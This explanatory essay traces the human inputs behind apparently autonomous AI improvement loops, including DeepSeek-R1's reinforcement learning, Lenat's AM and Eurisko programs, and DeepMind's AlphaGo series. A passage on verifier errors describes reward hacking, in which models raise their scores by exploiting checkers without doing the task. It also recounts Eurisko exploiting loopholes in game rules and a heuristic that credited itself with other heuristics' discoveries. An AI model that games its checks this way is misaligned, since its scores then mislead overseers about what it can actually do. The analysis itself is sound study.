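# Hidden human contributions to apparently autonomous AI improvement loops

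## What is an improvement loop, and where can people enter it?

An improvement loop is a cycle in which an AI system produces candidates, scores them, and uses the scores to change itself or its next candidates. The candidates may be answers to mathematics questions, computer programs, moves in a game, or new versions of the system's own code. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently capable machine could design better machines. Around 1980 Douglas Lenat ran Eurisko, a program that revised its own rules of thumb, and he edited its work between runs. Research on such systems has since grown quickly. For *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) gathered 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026. Of these, 74% dated from 2026, though the sample leans towards recent work.

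People choose the problems these systems work on, write the scoring procedures, build the software in which the systems act, and decide when to stop, although writers often describe the systems as improving themselves. A human input is anything a person supplies that changes what a loop produces or what its makers report about it. Researchers disagree about how much these inputs contribute and how to divide credit between a loop and its designers, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing what a loop contains.

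### The parts of a loop

An improvement loop has six parts. The first is a starting system, which for a language model is the base model, a network already trained to predict text from a large and mostly human body of writing. The second is a source of tasks, which can be a fixed list of questions or a small set of examples, called seed data, that the system expands into many more. A generator, usually the model itself, produces candidates for each task. A verifier checks whether each candidate is correct or rates how good it is. An update rule uses the verifier's results to change the system, and a stopping rule ends the process.

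Verifiers differ in what they can guarantee. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, while a test suite accepts any program that passes the tests, including some faulty ones. Chen and colleagues reserve the word "verifier" for procedures guaranteed to be sound and call the rest judges. Much of the literature on training language models also uses "verifier" for answer checkers and test suites.

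When the system is an agent, meaning a model that takes actions and observes their results, its tasks come inside an environment. The environment is the real or simulated setting where the agent acts, together with its tools, starting states and scoring. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) give the example of a coding agent that must resolve an issue on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The text of the issue sets the goal, the stored code is the state the agent works on, and the test suite supplies the reward. They also write that the well-known earlier successes of reinforcement learning, such as Atari games and Go, each relied on heavy engineering for one domain.

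The technical overview *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle differently, into five components: acquiring data, selecting data, optimising the model, refining its answers during use, and continuously evaluating the whole. None of these is a stopping rule, and the overview lists when to stop iterating as an open problem, so for now somebody has to decide.

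### One cycle with eight attempts

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, and a verifier, rather than a human rater, sets the reward. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes the method as especially useful for mathematics and coding, where software can often check correctness. In one of the better documented cases, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) reports that the Chinese company's model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from RLVR alone, without worked human solutions to imitate at that stage. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

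Suppose the problem is 17 × 24 − 9. The data set holds the question and a reference answer, 399. Software places the question in a template with instructions to reason first and then answer. The model writes eight separate attempts. It picks each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random, according to the probabilities it has learned, so the attempts differ. DeepSeek used sixteen attempts per question, but this example uses eight to keep the arithmetic short.

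The verifier extracts the final answer from each attempt and compares it with 399, without checking the reasoning. A match gets a reward of 1 and anything else gets 0. Three attempts match.

DeepSeek's update rule, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), grades each attempt against the other attempts at the same question:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

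The mean is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is about 0.484, so each of the three accepted attempts has an advantage of about +1.29 and each of the five rejected attempts about −0.77. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of the accepted attempts slightly more probable and those of the rejected attempts slightly less probable. To limit the size of this update, a clipping term caps the credit for a large change in an attempt's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from an earlier copy of itself. The updated model writes the next attempts.

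This calculation does not check the arithmetic. Suppose one of the accepted attempts calculated 17 × 24 as 418, then mistakenly subtracted 19 and got 399. It receives the same advantage of +1.29 as a sound solution, and the rule applies that advantage to every token, including those containing the two errors. If one of the rejected attempts reached 399 correctly but put it where the checker does not look, training pushes the model away from that attempt. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) states the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) includes an extreme case in which a fair coin flip replaces each of the verifier's marks, and the formula still produces advantages as before.

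A reward hack is behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the designers meant the score to measure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) gives a simple explanation of why training alone does not remove hacks. RLVR maximises the probability that the verifier accepts a response, which is the chance of a correct response plus the chance of a hack. If a model goes from 30% correct answers and 10% hacks to 15% correct answers and 45% hacks, its score rises from 40% to 60% even though it has become worse at the task.

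### Where people acted in that cycle

No person needs to intervene between the question and the update. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training used 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Examining each part of the loop shows where people contributed.

Someone had to supply the questions and their answers. The supplement to the *Nature* version of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) describes 26,000 mathematics questions drawn from exams and competitions, each with a reference answer. DeepSeek left out proofs because their correctness is difficult to determine, so the verifier's limits shaped the list of tasks before training on them began.

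The loop needs a base model that already succeeds sometimes. If all eight attempts at a question fail, or all eight succeed, the formula makes every advantage zero and the model learns nothing from that question. A base model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries will fail on all eight attempts about 92% of the time. According to the *Nature* supplement, DeepSeek's base model was trained on a large amount of mathematics and code, which enabled it to produce plausible solutions from which reinforcement learning could select the good ones.

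People also wrote the template, the checker and the update rule, and the author list of *DeepSeek-R1* names some of them. Junxiao Song proposed GRPO and introduced the rule-based rewards for mathematics. Qihao Zhu and Zhihong Shao worked on the strategy for selecting training data, and Zhuoshu Li and Yu Wu led data labelling for the whole project. The team chose simple rules over a learned scoring model because it had observed that learned scorers are open to reward hacking in large-scale training.

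One human decision took effect while DeepSeek-R1-Zero was training. The software limited each attempt to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and to 65,536 after that. The paper attributes a marked jump in both performance and response length to this change, but elsewhere it describes the growth in the model's thinking time as "driven solely by intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications". These statements are partly compatible, because a higher limit permits longer answers without teaching the model how to use the extra tokens. The jump still depended on someone raising the limit. The description of the training settings does not specify whether the team scheduled the change from the start or made it after seeing the training curves, and it gives no rule for stopping at step 10,400.

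### Sorting the inputs by time, recurrence and visibility

People can contribute before, during or after a run, which is one execution of the loop with given settings. For example, they provide the questions and the checker before it, change settings in response to results during it, and choose which results to publish after it. When one run feeds the next, the same work can come after one and before the other. After DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, human annotators rewrote some of its reasoning in a more natural, conversational style. A language model then produced more examples using these as a guide, people checked its output, and the result became starting material for the successor model, DeepSeek-R1.

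Recurrence is how often people have to supply an input. Many loops can start from one base model, so its cost is easy to leave out. In Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (September 2025), Elizabeth Gibney reported that training R1 cost the equivalent of $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. The headline figure therefore covers about a twentieth of the total. A verifier for arithmetic, once written, works for any number of arithmetic questions, but not for a new kind of task. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on generating verifiers automatically, a task without a verifier cannot enter the loop until someone writes one, which is slow and expensive. An input that seems to be needed only once within one subject is therefore needed again whenever the loop has to cover new kinds of task.

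Visibility concerns where, if anywhere, a reader can learn of the input. DeepSeek's two models supply examples of each kind.

| Human input | Time | Recurrence | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text behind the base model | Before | Once, for many loops | General description in the supplement; the data unpublished |
| 26,000 mathematics questions with answers | Before | Again for each new subject | Description in the supplement; the data unpublished |
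| Template and rule-based rewards | Before | Again for each new kind of answer | Main text |
| Higher limit on length | During | Once | Main text, without a reason |
| Monitoring of the final training phase | During | Throughout that phase | Author list |
| Annotators' rewriting of reasoning (R1 only) | Between runs | Again for each new style or model | Supplement |

An input can be hidden without anyone meaning to conceal it. Journals push detail into supplements, and engineers may not think routine monitoring is worth describing. Gibney reported that DeepSeek added clarifications, including the kinds of data behind the model, in response to reviewers' comments. Developers can also be unaware of some inputs. DeepSeek collected ordinary web pages and e-books for its base model, then found that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model may therefore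 have absorbed another company's work, and whatever human effort went into it, without anyone at DeepSeek choosing to include it.

Hidden human contributions can mislead readers. DeepSeek-R1 tends to reason in the first person, which gives the impression of a mind at work. According to the *Nature* supplement, these vivid patterns mainly reflect heuristics that DeepSeek's engineers designed, and they may elicit unwarranted trust. Someone who had only used the model could not know this. Users probably know even less about the most advanced systems because, as Chen and colleagues point out, outsiders can observe the practice of frontier laboratories only through what those laboratories publish.

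### What the definitions settle in advance

Whether DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved itself depends largely on how self-improvement is defined. Yang and colleagues define it as a process in which a model repeatedly enhances its own capabilities without continuous human supervision. The loop must run without ongoing human annotation or correction, and each round must build on the last, but it may use teacher models, verifiers and other outside components. This definition doesn't count any input from before the run, however large. They write in the caption of their opening figure that humans "only bootstrap the system", but the definition cannot support the implication that the human contribution is small.

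Older definitions are stricter. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky reserved the term recursive self-improvement for changes that expand a system's capacity to improve, rather than its performance on tasks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the change is beneficial. The RLVR cycle above meets neither standard, because the model gets better at arithmetic while the questions, the checker and the update rule stay as their authors wrote them.

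*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) goes to the opposite extreme by proposing a law that no loop creates capability and every gain is imported. If this is a definition, it sets the loop's share at zero before any experiment, but if it is an empirical claim, testing it requires measuring what the system could already do, for instance how often the base model solves a problem when given hundreds of tries. It also proposes, more practically, that researchers report two numbers with each self-improvement result, one for what the loop amplified and one for what it imported.

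Distinguishing autonomy of execution from independence of origin clears up much of the confusion. A loop has autonomy of execution if nobody intervenes while it runs, and independence of origin if nobody supplied its parts. DeepSeek-R1-Zero comes close to autonomy of execution, though the change in the length limit may be an exception, but it is far from independence of origin. Conversely, a system could write its own tasks and checkers while a person approved every update.

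Common classifications record mainly the first property. Chen and colleagues sort loops by who validates an improvement: a person reviews each change, a person audits the outcomes of an automatic signal, or no human reviews anything. Nearly all the work in their survey falls into the second group. They acknowledge that the scheme takes the objective as given, so it does not record who chose it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) requires any claim of autonomous self-improvement to specify both the degree and the location of human involvement.

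A loop that runs without people can still be corrected by evidence from the outside world. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) contrasts an autonomous system with one whose training targets, evaluators and evidence all come from the same family of models. An agent that runs laboratory experiments and reads the instruments may need very little human labour, but the readings can still prove it wrong. A system that sets and grades its own tasks has no such check, so a rising score may show only that its answers match its own evaluations more often. On the paper's argument, removing people from a loop does not by itself undermine the claim that the system is getting better, but removing every outside source of correction does.

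## How much of Eurisko's success was Lenat's?

In July 1981 Douglas Lenat, then an assistant professor at Stanford University, entered a fleet of imaginary warships in the national tournament of a science-fiction war game. The fleet, which he had designed with the program Eurisko, beat every opponent. The organisers changed the rules in 1982, and he won again. Lenat controlled neither the rules nor the opponents, so the results are good evidence that the fleets were strong. They are weaker evidence of how much Eurisko contributed, because Lenat had written the program, described the game to it and edited its rules of thumb most mornings. He gave himself about 60% of the credit and Eurisko about 40%.

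### From AM to Eurisko

Lenat's earlier program Beings had already shown how easily a designer's knowledge can shape a result. In Beings, about a hundred sections of code acted as experts that cooperated to write other programs. Lenat told the journalist George Johnson for *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) that Beings reproduced a well-known program from another researcher's thesis and could do nothing else. He had given each expert only the facts required for that job. He concluded that knowing the target makes it too easy to reach, and looked for a task with no known target.

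Lenat chose mathematical research, and his doctoral thesis, *AM* (Lenat, 1976), describes a program that proposes new concepts and conjectures in elementary mathematics. AM stores each concept as a frame, a data structure with about 25 named slots, such as definition, examples, generalisations and worth. Lenat supplied 115 concepts from set theory, such as equality and union, and left most of their slots blank. He also wrote about 250 heuristics, rules of thumb for filling in slots, judging the results and creating new concepts. An agenda lists possible tasks and the reasons for each. AM repeatedly takes the task with the best reasons, runs the relevant heuristics, and adds any new tasks they generate to the agenda.

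AM's discovery of prime numbers shows how the parts work together. One heuristic is to study the inverse of any interesting function. Applied to multiplication, it produced the operation of finding a number's divisors. Another is to look at the inputs that give a function's most extreme outputs. This led AM to numbers with as few divisors as possible, and so to the primes.

AM defined about 200 new concepts. Lenat considered 130 of them acceptable and about two dozen significant, and he reported that all the discoveries came from "totally unguided runs". In the same passage, he added that the very best examples were fully developed only after he worked on AM's concepts by hand. The heuristics may also have contained guidance before a run began. Lenat acknowledged in a footnote that if he knew an idea beforehand, he might unconsciously have encoded a path to it in his heuristics.

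For that reason he gave special weight to two ideas that were new to him. One was the set of numbers that have more divisors than any smaller number, such as 12, which has six. The mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan had defined these numbers in 1915, but Lenat did not know this and had thought AM was wasting its time on them, so he probably did not steer the program there on purpose. The other idea applied Goldbach's conjecture, which is about sums of primes, to angles.

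Lenat told Johnson that after these early successes, the proportion of AM's concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that the program began defining such things as numbers that are both odd and even. He had written the heuristics for sets, and they suited numbers poorly. Adding some new ones by hand raised the proportion slightly. Eurisko was his attempt to build a program that could produce its own heuristics. It stores each heuristic as a frame with slots, like any other concept, so that heuristics can examine and modify other heuristics.

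### Building the 1981 fleet

The game was Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of up to about a hundred ships. The rules for ship design and combat fill more than a hundred pages. Lenat told Johnson that he had never played the game, and probably never watched it, before the tournament.

*EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) gives the fullest account of the work. Lenat and his colleagues added 146 frames to the program by hand. Each takes about half a page to describe, or roughly 73 pages in total. They cover weapons, armour, types of damage, playing a game and running a simulation. Three are heuristics that check whether a simulated battle has ended, project the likely winner and detect fights that would never end. The frame for a weapon called the energy gun lists Lenat as its creator and is dated 4 June 1981, a month before the tournament.

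Lenat also supplied a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each fairly fast and moderately armoured, with some small weapons and one enormous gun. This was close to what most entrants brought and to the fleet that the game's designers had calculated to be best with a mathematical model. It therefore gave Eurisko a competent conventional design but very few of the features that later won.

Lenat started the program by pointing a cursor at the topic of games on the screen. Eurisko then altered the number of ships, their sizes and their weapons, discarded designs that broke the rules, and simulated a battle between two fleets. After each battle it compared the winner with the loser and proposed many general rules that would each have favoured the winning design. It tested these against the records of earlier battles. If several rules survived, it built new fleets that each followed one rule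 and violated the others, and simulated battles between them. The changes were random at first, but the surviving rules gradually restricted which changes the program tried.

The battle simulation was the verifier in this loop, and its quality depended on how well Lenat had encoded the rulebook. In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983), he pointed out that a discovery program cannot discover anything its simulator doesn't model. With a simulator based on Newton's physics, it might rediscover Newton's laws but never relativity. This limitation hardly mattered for Traveller, because the tournament used the rules he had encoded.

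Lenat left the program running overnight on one or more Xerox computers. After about every twelve hours of machine time, he went through the results, deleted heuristics he considered invalid or undesirable, and rewarded those he understood and liked. A reward could affect later runs because Eurisko tended to select heuristics with a higher recorded worth.

By the time Lenat wrote the paper, the work had taken 1,300 hours of computing, or about 108 twelve-hour periods. If he began on the game around the date on the energy gun's frame, he had only about thirty mornings before the first tournament. Johnson reports that the program ran some 10,000 simulated battles before it arrived at the winning fleet, which would have averaged more than 300 for each morning's review. Lenat could judge the heuristics they produced, but he can hardly have studied every battle.

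### What won the tournaments

The final fleet had 96 ships. Of these, 75 were of one slow, heavily armoured type with many small weapons, and they did most of the fighting. In a typical battle, an opponent's 20 large ships sank about 15 of Eurisko's in the first exchange of fire and lost about 5. After the second exchange, the opponent had 11 ships and Eurisko had 70. After two more, the opponent had 1 ship and Eurisko had 46.

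Eurisko had summarised part of its experience in a heuristic that recommends a nearly extreme solution for almost every design decision. For example, the ships' agility was just above the minimum, and the fleet was just below the maximum size. Other features exploited oddities in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced its size to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

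Eurisko found its strangest ship by accident. In one simulation a lifeboat was the only survivor on its side, and the other fleet could not hit it in round after round. Eurisko then recommended including one such ship in every fleet, and searched for something that could destroy it. The search produced an unarmoured ship with slow engines, the best available guidance computer and a single, easily aimed weapon. That ship would have been nearly useless against a normal opponent.

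The small ship that Eurisko had produced mattered in the final, although it never fought. Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's side began to lose, it could leave only that ship in the front line, withdraw the others for repair and in effect restart the battle, repeating this until it was winning. The opponent made some calculations and surrendered, so Lenat's argument ended the match.

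For 1982 the organisers banned the repair of damaged ships, among other changes. Lenat told Johnson that they announced the final rules only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too little time for Eurisko in the first year. Many of its specific designs were now illegal or useless, but most of its general heuristics about the game still applied. This time most of its ships were very fast and had no armour. The nearly-extreme heuristic also led to a ship with almost no defence, and the opponent in the final resigned because of it. According to Lenat, the organisers then asked him not to compete again and said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won in 1983.

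The second victory suggests that the program had retained something more useful than one lucky design. It does not show how much of the success was Eurisko's and how much was Lenat's, because the heuristics that carried over had already been through his morning reviews.

### What could 60/40 measure?

Directly after describing those reviews, Lenat writes that the credit for the win "should be about 60/40% Lenat/EURISKO", and adds that the significant point is that neither could have won alone. He does not say what the percentages measure, or whether his 60% includes writing the program and entering the 146 frames or only the editing he has just described.

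Lenat credits Eurisko with all the innovative designs and design rules, so its share would be far above 40% if the percentages measured who had the ideas. Its share would also be more than half if they measured who recognised good ideas, because Lenat says the program recognised the importance of most of them and he noticed the rest. Both contributions were necessary, but that alone does not produce a ratio of 60 to 40.

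Lenat's 60% could also refer to the time he saved. He says he occasionally caught errors that would have wasted inordinate amounts of time before Eurisko corrected them. This is consistent with his claim that the program could not have won alone, because without his help it might have found the same fleet only after the tournament. But Lenat did not measure how much time he saved, so the 60% is probably an overall impression.

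Lenat's impression could be wrong in either direction. He wanted to show that a program could make discoveries, which gave him a reason to give Eurisko too much credit. But he doesn't describe any run without his edits, so he may have overestimated how much they helped. A later section discusses how to divide credit between a loop and its designers, but any method would need evidence about what happens when one of the contributions is missing.

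### Human work in mathematics and chip design

Lenat's paper mentions human contributions to Eurisko's work in several other subjects, which are easier to overlook than the 60/40 estimate. In mathematics, the program began with AM's set theory concepts and fifty heuristics that replaced most of AM's old set, which Lenat now counted as 243. He had condensed them with Woody Bledsoe and Herbert Simon, two established AI researchers, in work that began at Carnegie Mellon University in 1978. The fifty heuristics contained much of the same knowledge in a more general form, so the smaller number doesn't mean that Eurisko needed less human knowledge than AM.

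Eurisko rediscovered many of AM's results and went on to number theory, where Lenat "hand-smoothed" most of the concepts it found. For example, he replaced its valid but slow method of finding a number's factors with a fast one. Eurisko had still made the discovery, but later work could build on a better version than the program had produced. After about 500 hours, Eurisko had considered a thousand further concepts and judged 200 of them interesting, and people later confirmed that judgement. Eleven were valuable new heuristics. Lenat was disappointed that none of them was a powerful heuristic specific to set theory or number theory.

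Eurisko's search for new microchip components depended on how people chose to describe the devices. At first Eurisko combined electric fields and pieces of semiconductor, and it quickly produced well-known devices such as a common type of transistor. Lenat attributes this speed to the language that he and his colleagues had defined, in which these devices were short expressions. James Gibbons, a Stanford professor who acted as the project's expert, decided that they were working at too low a level. They switched to describing the paths along which current flows, assuming that Gibbons could find a way to build any interesting design.

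Heuristics about symmetry then led Eurisko to a compact device that computes two logical functions at once, and this device became the basic building block of the project's chip designs. Gibbons's decision had let the program reach new possibilities in a few steps, and Eurisko found the device among them. About one in 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device.

Some results depended less on expert direction. Lenat wrote Eurisko in the programming language Lisp, and the program could also examine Lisp's own functions. In one case, it added a quick test for identical objects to the start of a more general equality test. Lenat was surprised that this made the function faster, because it should have made little difference. The change had exposed a small fault in the version of Lisp he was using, and the maintainers then fixed it.

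The human contribution that took longest was improving how Eurisko represented heuristics. In 1976 each heuristic had one slot for its conditions and another for its actions, and either might hold more than a page of code. Small changes to that code almost always made it useless or worse. Over the next six years Lenat and his colleagues looked for patterns in the code and gave each pattern its own slot. For example, many heuristics ended by printing a message, so they moved those commands into a new slot for final printing. The average entry shrank from 60 lines to 3, and small changes began to produce a high proportion of sensible heuristics.

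Eurisko eventually did some of this work too. It produced seven useful new types of slot in mathematics, and when the list of parts in its chip designs became too long, it split the list by type of component. But people developed the method first, and Lenat had built the underlying representation language with Russ Greiner and Greg Harris. Lenat also wanted the program to change its own control code, the part that chooses tasks and runs heuristics, but its attempts always caused faults.

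The redesign also affects who deserves credit for the fleet. Lenat says that Eurisko used no new technique to derive rules from simulated battles, and that its apparent power came from a representation well suited to rules about designing Traveller ships. Much of what looked like learning in June 1981 therefore depended on decisions people had made over the previous five years.

### Why AM appeared to work

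Lenat developed his explanation of the slots while trying to understand why such simple changes had produced so much good mathematics in AM. Other researchers had found the AM thesis hard to evaluate. In *AM*, an article with the same main title as the thesis, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) argued that much AI research built large, impressive programs without stating their theoretical content clearly. They used AM as their example because its techniques remained obscure despite its performance. In the introduction, as it appears in Partridge's 1990 reprint, they warn that a researcher's written theory may differ from the program even as the program's success makes the theory look credible.

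This criticism affects how well anyone can measure the human contribution. One way to measure it is ablation, which means removing one component and seeing how much worse the result gets. Lenat tried a few ablations on AM. When he removed the concept of equality, the program no longer discovered numbers. When he gave every concept the same initial worth, it performed noticeably worse but did not collapse. However, he could not easily measure what each heuristic contributed because he had combined many of them into large pieces of code, even though his thesis lists them as separate rules.

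Lenat agreed with Ritchie and Hanna's general complaint about reporting standards, though he regretted that they had chosen AM to illustrate it. He maintained that he had described AM's control structure accurately and that the complexity lay in the rules. He gave a fuller answer with Brown in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*. They attributed AM's early success to a close match between mathematics and Lisp, and its eventual limit to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it opened up.

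AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tests whether something is an example of it. The test for a set of sets, for instance, checks that an object is a set and that each of its members is a set. If AM replaces "set" with "list" in both places, it gets a test for lists of lists, another meaningful concept. AM was therefore searching through short Lisp programs, many of which happen to define useful mathematics. Lenat gives some of the credit for this to John McCarthy, who created Lisp, and to Alonzo Church, the logician whose work Lisp drew on. Once AM's definitions had grown from a couple of lines to half a page, the same small changes rarely produced anything useful.

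Heuristics lack the natural match with Lisp that mathematics had by luck. Eurisko once generalised a heuristic by replacing "and" with "or" in the test for when it might be relevant. The altered heuristic passed this test much more often, but was truly relevant no more often than before. The redesign of the slots was an attempt to create a similar match for heuristics.

This explanation makes AM less mysterious and gives some of the credit to people who had never worked on it. It also partly answers the complaint that the program lacked a theory, because it predicts that a discovery program should do well where small changes to its representations preserve meaning, and badly elsewhere. Lenat admitted that his evidence was circular, since he had drawn his conclusions from the same successes and failures they were meant to explain, and that only work in new subjects could test them.

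There was little later work. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a success for its novel behaviour but a methodological failure, because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to explain its results. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, was kinder to Lenat, noting that AI researchers usually left a project alone after it briefly became famous, whereas Lenat had tried to explain and fix AM's problems.

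Ken Haase was also rebuilding Eurisko at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as a program called Cyrano. Starting from operations on sets, Cyrano produced the concept of numbers and various operations on them. Because someone other than Lenat could get results of this kind, they seem less likely to have depended on undisclosed tricks in his code. But a person still chose Cyrano's starting concepts, and its work on numbers has no bearing on who deserves credit for the fleet.

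### Did the fleet need Eurisko?

Sceptics have suggested that Lenat won because he could simulate thousands of battles while his opponents worked by hand. On this view, almost any program that automated the dice and the bookkeeping would have been enough, and the heuristics added little. Lenat's own account gives this some support, since he says that most of the battles were tactically trivial because fleet design decided them, and he describes Eurisko's discoveries as loopholes in the rules. He also reports that the second-place fleet was similar to his, though less extreme. Unless that entrant had a comparable program, a person could come close to the winning design without one.

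Lenat argued that simpler methods would probably have failed because there were too many possible fleets. A ship had about fifty parameters with roughly ten values each, which allows about 10<sup>50</sup> designs. That number rules out an exhaustive search and makes purely random sampling hopeless. The size of the search space is a weaker argument against a program that makes small changes to a fleet and keeps whatever wins, because such a program needs to examine only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. The game designers' computer model, which settled on about twenty large ships, is not a good comparison either, because it used linear programming, a method of optimising under fixed constraints, and did not learn from simulated battles.

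Eurisko's work on biological evolution gives better evidence that the heuristics helped. Simulated animals competed, and the fittest produced altered offspring. Lenat reports that the animals hardly improved when the alterations were random, but improved quickly once heuristics guided them. He describes no such comparison for Traveller. A fair test would give a simple program the same starting fleet, simulator and 10,000 battles, then set its best fleet against Eurisko's.

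For decades no outsider could attempt this with the original program, because Lenat kept its code private and later said he had no copy. In November 2023, after Lenat's death, a programmer who calls himself White_Flame searched an archive of old Stanford computer files for file names from the AM thesis and found both AM and Eurisko. He describes the code in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO* as dense and often uncommented. The archive also contains files related to Traveller, but they are less clearly organised than AM's, and he could say only that the code looked as if it might be complete. Another user has since run Eurisko on a modern version of its original software with almost no changes.

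With the code, researchers can check the published descriptions against the programs, as Ritchie and Hanna wanted. The code may also help establish who made what, because each of Eurisko's frames has a slot that names its creator, either a person or the heuristic that produced it. These records need some care, because one heuristic came to enter its own name as a discoverer of other heuristics' finds. A frame may also record both its original and current worth, but a difference between the two does not show whether Lenat or the program changed it.

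Lenat's deletions are harder to recover. A heuristic he removed one morning in June 1981 leaves no frame behind, so only a series of saved versions or a written log could show what he rejected. If the Traveller files prove complete, researchers could still test how much his editing mattered by running the program many times from the same starting fleet, without any morning edits, and counting how often it arrived at something like the winning design. But every run would still begin with the 146 frames that people had entered by hand.

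## What did game-playing programs still need after human games were removed?

Lenat described no run of Eurisko without his morning edits, so nobody can tell how much they contributed. Between 2016 and 2019, the AI company DeepMind came closer to testing what happens when human input is removed, with four game-playing programs: AlphaGo, AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero and MuZero. Each new program did without some human input that the previous one had used and played at least as well, though people still chose the games.

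| Program | What DeepMind removed | What people still supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Nothing yet (start of the series) | Expert games, hand-made features, rules and simulator, scoring, network design, search method, settings |
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Expert games, hand-made features | Rules and simulator, scoring, the board's symmetries, network design, search method, settings tuned for Go |
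| AlphaZero (2017) | Symmetries, nearly all tuning for particular games | Rules and simulator, scoring, coding of boards and moves, network design, search method, shared settings |
| MuZero (2019) | Rules inside the search | Simulator outside the search, scoring, coding of boards and screens, network design, search method, settings |

### AlphaGo's human teachers

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 board, each trying to surround more territory. A position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can examine every continuation. A program has to judge which moves to examine and who is ahead.

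In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016), Silver, Huang and colleagues trained a network for AlphaGo to choose promising moves by imitating people. After training on 30 million positions from an online Go server, it predicted the human player's next move 57.0% of the time. Its input included hand-designed features of the position. With only the raw board and the previous moves, accuracy was 55.7%. The hand-designed features therefore added only 1.3 percentage points, but the team found that small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength.

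AlphaGo already used some self-play. A copy of its network trained to imitate human moves played against its own earlier versions until it beat the original in more than 80% of games. But in the full program, the weaker original was better at proposing moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a varied set of good moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on the single best one, which would mean the human games supplied variety as well as skill.

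AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in October 2015. A later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016.

### Self-play with tree search

AlphaGo Zero, described in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, began with random weights and no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues gave it a single network that outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the game's result, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.

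Before every move, the program ran 1,600 simulations. Each started from the current position and worked down a tree of possible continuations, at each step taking the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N)

Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through this move. P is the network's probability for the move, N is the number of simulations that have taken it, and the total visits are the sum of N over all moves available in the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores. A move with a high P and few visits gets a large bonus, which shrinks as its visits accumulate. When a simulation reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it and the program adds the result to the averages for every move on the path.

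The search usually chose better moves than the network alone, so the network could learn from them. For example, if the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but its continuations keep turning out well and 800 of the 1,600 simulations go through it, the search gives the move a probability of 50%. During the first 30 moves of a training game, the program picked moves at random in proportion to how many simulations went through each one. After that, it played the move with the most simulations. The designers also added random noise to the network's probabilities at the start of each search, so that the program might try any move. This noise supplied some of the variety that AlphaGo had taken from human games.

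The same player took both sides, so the opponent was always equally strong. When a game ended, software scored it according to the rules. Training then reduced this quantity for positions from recent games:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + a penalty on large weights

Here z is the actual result, v is the network's estimate of it, π is the search's probabilities and p is the network's. In the example, training would raise the move's probability from 10% towards 50%. It would also raise the network's value for the position if the player to move went on to win, and lower it otherwise. The improved network then guided the next searches. At first, when the network's values were meaningless, the scores of finished games were the only source of information about good play.

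After every 1,000 training steps, the new version played 400 games against the best one so far and replaced it if it won more than 55%. The main run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games without human intervention. The preparation relied more on people, because the team had chosen the search settings using an automatic optimiser and a network from a preliminary run. The team optimised these settings again for a 40-day run, using the network from the three-day run.

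### Did the human games help?

To compare self-play with imitation, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design on human games. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting experts' moves and the results of professional games, but the self-taught player beat it within 24 hours of training. Because the networks had the same design, this is good evidence that self-play produced a stronger player than imitation did. The second network never went on to self-play, so the experiment doesn't show that human games are useless as a starting point.

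AlphaGo Master, another DeepMind program, comes closer to that test. It used AlphaGo Zero's network design and learning algorithm but started from human games, and it lost to the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. It also kept the hand-made features and the older method of evaluating positions by playing them out quickly to the end, so the match cannot show which of these differences held it back.

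The best-known result is the three-day version's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee, but the two programs differed in much more than their training data. When the team trained several networks on the same fixed set of games, a newer type of network added more than 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining the separate networks for moves and values into one added about 600 more. People made both design choices, so the 100–0 score partly reflects better engineering.

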